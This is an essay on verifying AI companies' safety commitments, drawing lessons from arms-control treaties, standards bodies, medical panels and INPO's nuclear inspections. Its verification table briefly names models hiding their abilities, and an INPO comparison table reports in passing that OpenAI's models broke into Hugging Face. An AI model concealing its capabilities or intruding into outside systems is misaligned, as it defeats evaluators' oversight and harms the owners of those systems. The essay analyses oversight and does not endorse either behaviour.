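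But somebody would still have to demand an outside review. Anthropic's trustees can already require one by themselves, and they had not done so for the company's August Risk Report. Routine inspections avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation. The chemical treaty also provides for these, and they take place regularly at declared industrial plants. Embedded evaluators would do something similar inside AI companies.

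### The Montreal Protocol's calendar

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to consult experts on a schedule. They must reassess their controls at least every four years and convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand. The panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points to the treaty as one that nearly every country joined.

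After the experts report, the governments decide whether to tighten the limits. They try to reach consensus first. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, as long as this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification.

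In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries brought their date forward to 1996. Over those years, the evidence of damage to the ozone layer and the supply of substitutes both grew.

Governments could discuss stronger controls without first needing a finding that the world had crossed a threshold. A divided panel could make agreement harder, but it could not stop them from meeting. The technology panel has also been able to include people from affected industries, who know which substitutes work, with less risk because it does not have the final vote.

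Anthropic's regular Risk Reports already provide part of such a calendar. The company could promise that at each report it will publish an outside panel's recommendation, then decide whether to tighten its safeguards, and explain any refusal. This would be weaker than a consensus trigger because the company could still refuse, but the company would find it much harder to avoid making a decision.

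The ozone treaty had advantages that AI lacks. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, acceptable substitutes existed or were in development, and scientists could measure the atmosphere without any producer's permission. The treaty's four-year assessment cycle is also far too slow for AI, given that ChatGPT had only just come out four years before December 2026.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then violated it by running an enormous secret weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted this in 1992.

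From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. Both objections had some merit. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory can do dangerous work, so inspectors would have needed extensive access to learn even a little.

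A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, alleging that the United States supported military biological work in Ukraine. When Russia proposed an investigation, two council members voted for it, three voted against and ten abstained. The council had no report on the laboratories from independent inspectors, so its members decided the matter on political grounds.

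For verification, AI software resembles biology more than nuclear weapons. Data centres are easy to see, but a finished model can fit on a few drives, and the same model can help a chemistry student or a poisoner. If a company promises not to build something dangerous but gives outsiders no access, the public has roughly what the biological weapons treaty provides. The promise may strengthen a norm, and it gives critics something to cite if a violation becomes public, but it does little to uncover violations.

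### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show that a country is complying can threaten that country's security. Suppose a rival needs to see six of a country's ten military sites before it will trust an agreement, but could plan a successful attack after seeing four. Then no level of openness satisfies both sides. If a new technique lets the rival get the same assurance from three sites, an agreement becomes possible.

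Since the bombing, Iran has had a military reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, even if it plans nothing illegal. It would have the same reason if it were building a weapon, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence alone whether it is.

Managed access partly reconciles inspection with secrecy. Under the chemical treaty, a country can protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. The country must still make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance by other means, and inspectors must assess in their report how much access it gave them. The test ban treaty has similar rules and explicitly forbids using confidentiality to hide a violation.

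A measurement can sometimes show whether a country is complying with a treaty without revealing much else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister, without seeing how the Soviet Union built its warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal, based on this treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to distinguish.

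METR already works under a rough form of managed access at Anthropic, since it can disclose whether the company has redacted its findings. The treaties also require alternative proof when access is withheld, a rule worth copying. If a company withheld its training methods, for example, it might have to let evaluators run agreed tests on the finished model and publish a yes or no answer. This won't work when the secret is the best evidence. Evaluators trying to judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research need to know about that research, which is also what competitors would most like to see.

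### What outsiders could check in AI

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused on computing hardware, because large training runs need a lot of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether model evaluation results are authentic. Most of these methods are still immature.

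| What an outsider wants to know | Possible evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, inspections, signals from the chips | Some chips never enter the records |
| Whether known chips are training a large model | Power use, network traffic, rerunning samples of the work | A developer spreads the training over many sites |
| Whether a test result is genuine | A secure record linking the result to a particular model | The test itself is poor |
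| Whether a model has hidden abilities | More testing, study of the model's internal workings | The model can do more than it shows |
| What the developer intends | Documents, interviews, whistleblowers | People lie or change their minds |

The first three rows are mostly engineering problems. The last two are harder, and most consensus triggers for dangerous capabilities depend at least partly on the fourth. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that can detect harmful behavior in advance. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, does not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. So a panel may know exactly how many chips a company used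 and still disagree about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. One layer is on the chips, others use separate equipment in the data centre, such as taps on network cables, and the rest rely on people, including whistleblowers.

Rerunning part of the work is one of the more promising ideas. A developer records what its chips did and saves the state of the work at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trust and compare the answers. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the intervals and the inspectors check 60, their chance of catching at least one false record is

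1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Inspectors need to repeat only a tiny part of a long training run to check it. But this works only if every false record produces a detectable mismatch, and inspectors would still learn nothing about chips the developer never declared.

#### Limits that wear out

Limits based on computing power also become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose an agreement forbids unsupervised training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Such a run would take about 9,600 chips for a month. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, two years later a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing, or about 1,100 chips for a month. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites, or the members would have to keep lowering the limit, as the ozone treaty's members did.

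Gan models another way that verification gets harder over time. Two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other, but both keep installing computers. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after two years each country has 16 times as much, and the follower would need only 5.74 months.

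The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed.

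These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so they are unsuitable for planning. But their direction seems right, and it matters for expert panels. A panel that took four months to agree that a party had cheated would use up most of the 5.74 months in Gan's example. By contrast, the test ban treaty requires inspectors to arrive within six days of the request.

### Where the comparison fails

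AI models are harder to count than warheads. Building a second warhead takes nuclear material, specialised workers and time, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in hours. Inspectors who watch one copy being destroyed cannot tell whether others remain. This is a good reason to count chips instead, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material.

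The same review quotes a more hopeful view from the researcher Mauricio Baker, that suitable preparations could reduce the problems to a level that nuclear arms control handled successfully. He may well be right about large data centres. But the nuclear system took decades to build and still has serious gaps, and Baker's argument is more about hardware than about what a finished model can do.

Companies can also rewrite their own promises, but a country cannot rewrite a treaty on its own. It can leave, but it has to give 90 days' notice under the chemical treaty, and six months' under the test ban once that is in force. Countries do leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But with notice, the other members learn of the change and have time to respond.

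Anthropic's policy has no notice period for changes. The company could add a 90-day notice period, but its board could later remove it. A treaty is difficult to rewrite because the other members have to agree. To get the same protection, a company would have to make its commitment to someone who could refuse to release the company from it, for example by signing a contract with its rivals or a government.

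## What standards bodies and professional bodies show

Treaty councils settle disagreements by vote. The committees that write technical standards try to avoid voting, and have fairly detailed rules for deciding when experts count as agreeing even though some still object. Medical panels have had to deal with members who take money from the companies they judge, and nuclear operators have inspected one another for more than forty years.

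### When one expert keeps objecting

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission share one set of rules, and the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus "need not imply unanimity", but the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

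Suppose one delegate objects to a draft at every meeting. The committee's leaders first decide whether this is sustained opposition, meaning that an important interest has maintained the objection at minuted meetings and that the objection is incompatible with what the other members want. If it isn't, they record the objection and carry on. If it is, they must try in good faith to resolve it. The delegate can appeal, but cannot block the draft if these efforts fail.

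The leaders also decide, case by case, which interests are concerned. On an AI panel, a chair with this power could treat four worried virologists either as an important interest or as individuals whose objections the panel had rejected.

National standards bodies then vote on the finished draft. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If only participating members vote, at least three-quarters of their votes must be in favor. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If a panel of fifteen used the same counting rule and split 9 to 6, support would be 60 percent if all six opponents submitted technical comments, but 75 percent (9 of 12) if only three did.

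An AI panel could easily copy this rule. A member who wanted to block a finding would have to put an argument on record, where others could challenge it, instead of just voting no. A determined blocker will write something plausible, but that is still better than an unexplained no vote.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers write the internet's protocols, requires only what it calls rough consensus. It has no formal members, so it has no clear way to decide who could vote. At meetings, participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting hands. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, complained that chairs had begun to treat the hum as a vote, and argued that they should check whether the group has answered each objection, however many people share it.

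He gives two extreme examples. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus. In the second, a few experts choose a well-known algorithm after explaining to one colleague why they prefer it to his own. The colleague recruits a hundred people to object, mostly from his company, but none of them can add to his argument. The chair may still declare rough consensus, with five people for and a hundred against.

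A persistent objector gets a reasoned answer and can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal. An objector who gives up from exhaustion has not agreed, and neither have two people who drop their objections to each other's proposals as a trade.

An advantage of this approach for AI is that ten researchers who repeat one report would count as one argument, which Goldman's reasoning about experts who copy one another supports. But the outcome depends on the chair, so a company would only need to capture one person. Resnick also concedes that an appeals body would find the hundred-to-five case incredibly difficult to sort out.

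A deeper problem is that standards committees mostly make choices, whereas a consensus trigger usually needs a finding of fact. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal. An engineer can live with a data format she finds ugly, but a virologist who believes that a model is dangerous can't accept the claim that it is safe. Engineers can also build a protocol and see if it works. Rough consensus would therefore be better suited to choosing a test, its pass mark and the resulting safeguards than to judging a particular model.

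### The American safeguards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards. One of them, the Laser Institute of America, quotes ANSI's definition of consensus as "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity" in its *Z136 Consensus Process*. ANSI's (2025) minimum procedures include four relevant safeguards.

| Safeguard | What ANSI requires | Use in a consensus trigger |
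|---|---|---|
| Open participation | Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, without undue cost or unreasonable demands for qualifications | Limited, because the panel needs experts and will see secrets; the public could still comment on the questions and tests |
| Balance | No interest group should dominate | Good, if the limit fits the voting rule |
| Written answers | Each objector learns in writing what happened to the objection and why; voters see the unresolved ones and may change their votes | Good, and cheap |
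| Appeal | People harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, including against a failure to act | Good, if the policy names who may appeal |

ANSI's historical criterion for safety standards limits any one interest group to one-third of the seats, but ANSI can approve another formula. An organisation that misses the target has to look for more members from other groups. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

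The limit fits ANSI's example voting rule, which requires most members to vote and two-thirds of those voting yes or no to approve. On a body of fifteen, five manufacturers voting no can't block a standard that the other ten support. But if one of those ten is absent, the remaining nine make up only 64 percent of the vote, and the standard fails.

A panel that requires twelve votes out of fifteen would need a stricter limit on seats for AI companies. Any four members could block a finding, so companies with a third of the seats would have a veto. To prevent that, their share of seats can't exceed the share of opposing votes the rule tolerates, which here is one-fifth, or three seats.

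The drafters would also have to decide who counts as industry. ANSI typically classifies consultants by whoever employs or sponsors them, and members must disclose outside funding so that others can check the classification. Under that rule, an evaluator whose work a developer funds might take one of the industry's three seats.

The right to appeal against inaction is perhaps the most useful of these rules, because a panel that never reaches a decision can leave a company free to continue. ANSI allows such appeals at any time, but the person appealing has to show harm, and a member of the public could hardly show that a panel's inaction on pathogens had harmed them in particular. A safety commitment would do better to give this right of appeal to a named outsider, such as an evaluator or a public health agency.

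The appeals that ANSI requires cover only procedure, including whether a technical issue got a fair hearing. The same limit seems right for AI safety commitments, because a company that could reargue the science on appeal could postpone every unwelcome finding.

### Money on medical panels

Medical guideline panels tell doctors which treatments to use, and many of their members take money from companies that make those treatments. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues surveyed guideline authors in 2002. Of those who replied, 87 percent had some tie to the drug industry and 59 percent had ties to companies whose drugs their guideline covered. Only 7 percent thought their own ties had influenced the recommendations, but 19 percent thought their colleagues' ties had.

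Only about half of the authors answered, so the exact figures are uncertain. A 2011 study by Jennifer Neuman and colleagues checked 288 members of American and Canadian panels on diabetes and high cholesterol, and found that 52 percent had conflicts of interest. The share was 16 percent on government-sponsored panels and 69 percent on the others. So a sponsor that wants experts without conflicts can apparently find them, at least in a field as large as medicine.

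In the same year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, published rules for trustworthy guidelines:

- Candidates declare their interests in writing before the panel chooses its members.
- Members sell relevant investments and stop marketing or advisory work for affected companies.
- Where possible, nobody on the panel has a conflict. If it can't do without some conflicted experts, they must be a minority.
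- The chair has no conflict.
- Funders play no part in writing the guideline.

On a panel of fifteen, a minority with conflicts of interest could still be seven people, and only four are needed to block a finding that requires twelve votes. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are stricter about conflicts, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company.

#### Does disclosure or exclusion change anything?

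Disclosing conflicts of interest may not help much on its own. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Guessing the value of coins is very different from the work of a medical panel, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

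Conflicts of interest seem to have a modest effect on actual recommendations. In 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled studies of guidelines and found that guidelines with conflicted authors were about 1.26 times as likely to favor the treatment as those without. The uncertainty range was 0.93 to 1.69, so conflicts may have made no difference.

Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote on individual drugs, so their records can be used to test whether excluding members with conflicts of interest would change the outcome. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings and found that at least one member had a disclosed conflict at 73 percent of them. Removing the conflicted members' votes would have tended to make the margins less favorable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

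That is reassuring for a committee that decides by majority, but less so for a consensus trigger. If a finding needs twelve of fifteen votes, losing two can turn it into a deadlock, so a bias too small to matter at the Food and Drug Administration could decide the outcome.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of the same committees found that members with ties only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An AI evaluator who works for five rival developers may similarly be safer to rely on than one who depends on a single developer, but could still be too lenient toward the industry as a whole.

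Experts with conflicts of interest often know the most, so excluding them can deprive a panel of expertise. The American College of Chest Physicians tried a compromise for its 2012 guidelines on preventing blood clots. It put methods experts without conflicts in charge of each chapter and limited conflicted specialists' role in the final recommendations. The new edition contained far fewer strong recommendations than the previous one, but the college had also become stricter about evidence, so it's hard to know how much the conflict rules contributed. An AI panel could similarly take evidence from company researchers but let only others vote.

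### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and is the best-known example of an industry judging its own members. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published INPO's account of its methods in May 2026.

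INPO's board consists mainly of its members' chief executives. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. An inspection works roughly like this:

1. INPO follows each plant's performance data continuously, looking for early signs of decline.
2. About every two years a team visits. Full peer reviews, which have usually involved 18 to 25 people, alternate with smaller visits.
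3. The inspectors watch people at work, including operators handling simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with standards that go beyond the legal minimum.
4. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the operator's chief executive the result in person.
5. The operator has to fix the problems, and INPO checks that it has.

NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

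INPO has no legal power over its members, but it can take a dispute to a company's chief executive, then to the company's board, and finally suspend the company's membership. It also gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

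#### Why they put up with it

A careless reactor operator endangers every other operator's business, partly because they share the cost of a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage to the public exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it, every reactor operator has to contribute. The public reaction could do even more harm. The Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to speed up its exit from nuclear power, although no German plant was involved.

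Inspection can also pay for itself. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year and comes mainly from its 22 members, who pay an average of about $5 million each. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing one such shutdown every two years would cover an average member's dues.

INPO's record is good. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's head at the time said that a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by the time he spoke. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none. Regulation, better equipment and experience must have helped too.

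Operators also accept inspection because the results stay private. INPO argues that if the public could read its reports, staff would be less candid and companies more defensive. However, in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The public might therefore not have known about these problems. GAO recommended that the regulator publish its notices anyway.

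One rule limits INPO's secrecy. If INPO discovers a breach of federal regulations, it tells the operator to report the breach, and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the operator does not.

#### Would it work between AI companies?

| What makes INPO work | Position in AI |
|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all of them | Partly true: after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, European officials questioned Anthropic too |
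| Members can share know-how safely | Mostly false: training methods and unreleased models are what rivals most want to see |
| A shared insurer reads the scores | No equivalent among frontier developers |
| A regulator with legal power stands behind it | Weak: no American agency licenses frontier models |
| Inspectors know what good practice looks like | Only in some areas, such as computer security |

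Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI companies. For most of INPO's history, American utilities had local monopolies, so an operator in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to maintain a valve. Some utilities now compete, and INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. That rule is reasonable for valve maintenance, but an OpenAI researcher who learned a better training method during a two-week inspection of Anthropic could not forget it afterward.

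Rivals also have more incentive to be harsh or lenient for the wrong reasons, since a competitor's carelessness can release Anthropic from a duty to delay. In the nuclear industry, a low inspection score at one plant doesn't allow another to skip maintenance.

Some parts of the arrangement would still carry over. AI companies could lend staff to an independent body for two years, with a ban on returning to related work for some time afterwards. They could ask it to inspect security and incident handling first, where good practice is fairly settled and much of the work reveals nothing about how to train a model. The rule on reporting breaches to the regulator would be easy to copy.

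Private scores are less suitable for these commitments. INPO's ratings can stay private because their purpose is to help a chief executive improve a plant, and the NRC does its own inspections regardless of the ratings. But other companies have to know the result for a rival clause to work, and the public has to know it if the promise was made to them. The body could publish only whether a company had passed and keep its detailed criticism private.

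INPO also avoids lobbying for nuclear power, because lobbying could make it look less objective. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a similar body. The commission wanted self-policing to supplement government enforcement, according to testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee. The commission also warned that the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote standards and lobbied, was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The industry then set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

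Even INPO is finding it hard to recruit companies that don't feel their survival depends on the older operators'. Of nine start-ups in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit fully. Frontier AI developers are more like these start-ups than like the utilities of 1979, because they move fast and no accident has yet threatened to close all of them.

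### Europe's late standards

The European Union relies on standards to turn the AI Act's general duties into detailed requirements. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, by April 2025.

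The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for standards supporting the EU AI Act. In October 2025 they agreed to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to publish a standard after a favorable first vote, without the usual second one. This saves months but removes a stage at which objectors could be heard. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

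A developer whose safety commitment depended on these standards could have waited years for its duties to begin. The committee's makeup is also a concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards worked for companies or consultancies. That share is well above the one-third that ANSI has historically allowed a single group on safety standards, but it does not prove that companies dominated the committee, since makers and users of AI often want different things.

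The Commission used a code of practice for frontier models, which these standards were not written for. Independent experts took comments from about a thousand interested parties and drafted the code in less than a year. The chairs decided what went into the text, much as chairs do under rough consensus. This process was quicker, but companies could decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

### What could an AI auditor certify?

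Auditors can already certify that an AI company has procedures for identifying and handling risks. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI risks, and in 2025 they published one for the organisations that audit companies against it. Anthropic obtained a certificate under the 2023 standard in January 2025. Such a certificate provides very little evidence about whether a given model could help someone make a pathogen.

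New organisations want to go further. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It works on how others should audit companies but does not audit them itself. He and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing, close to what companies already allow, to checks thorough enough to support a treaty. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, has written a standard for the access, independence and openness that an outside evaluation needs.

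Both efforts mostly concern the conditions of an audit. A profession also needs its members to reach similar conclusions from similar evidence, and there is little sign of that yet for dangerous capabilities. In 2025, two auditors could have certified opposite conclusions if one relied on the written virology test and the other on the laboratory trial with novices. METR and Anthropic had almost the same estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, but they drew somewhat different conclusions from it.

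The field could measure how closely its evaluators agree by giving five teams the same model and the same internal documents. The teams would work separately for a month and publish their conclusions on the same day. If four or five of them agreed on most questions, a certificate from any one of them would be informative. If they split, a certificate would mainly reflect the company's choice of auditor.

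In the meantime, auditors could reasonably certify narrower claims: that the company ran the tests it described, ran them on the model it released, reported all the results, and switched on the safeguards it promised. Checking these claims is close to what a financial auditor does, and would catch some serious failures. There will be paid demand for this work once the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Developers will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies did with their financial auditors before the Enron scandal and still do, although the United States created a public board in 2002 to inspect the accountants.
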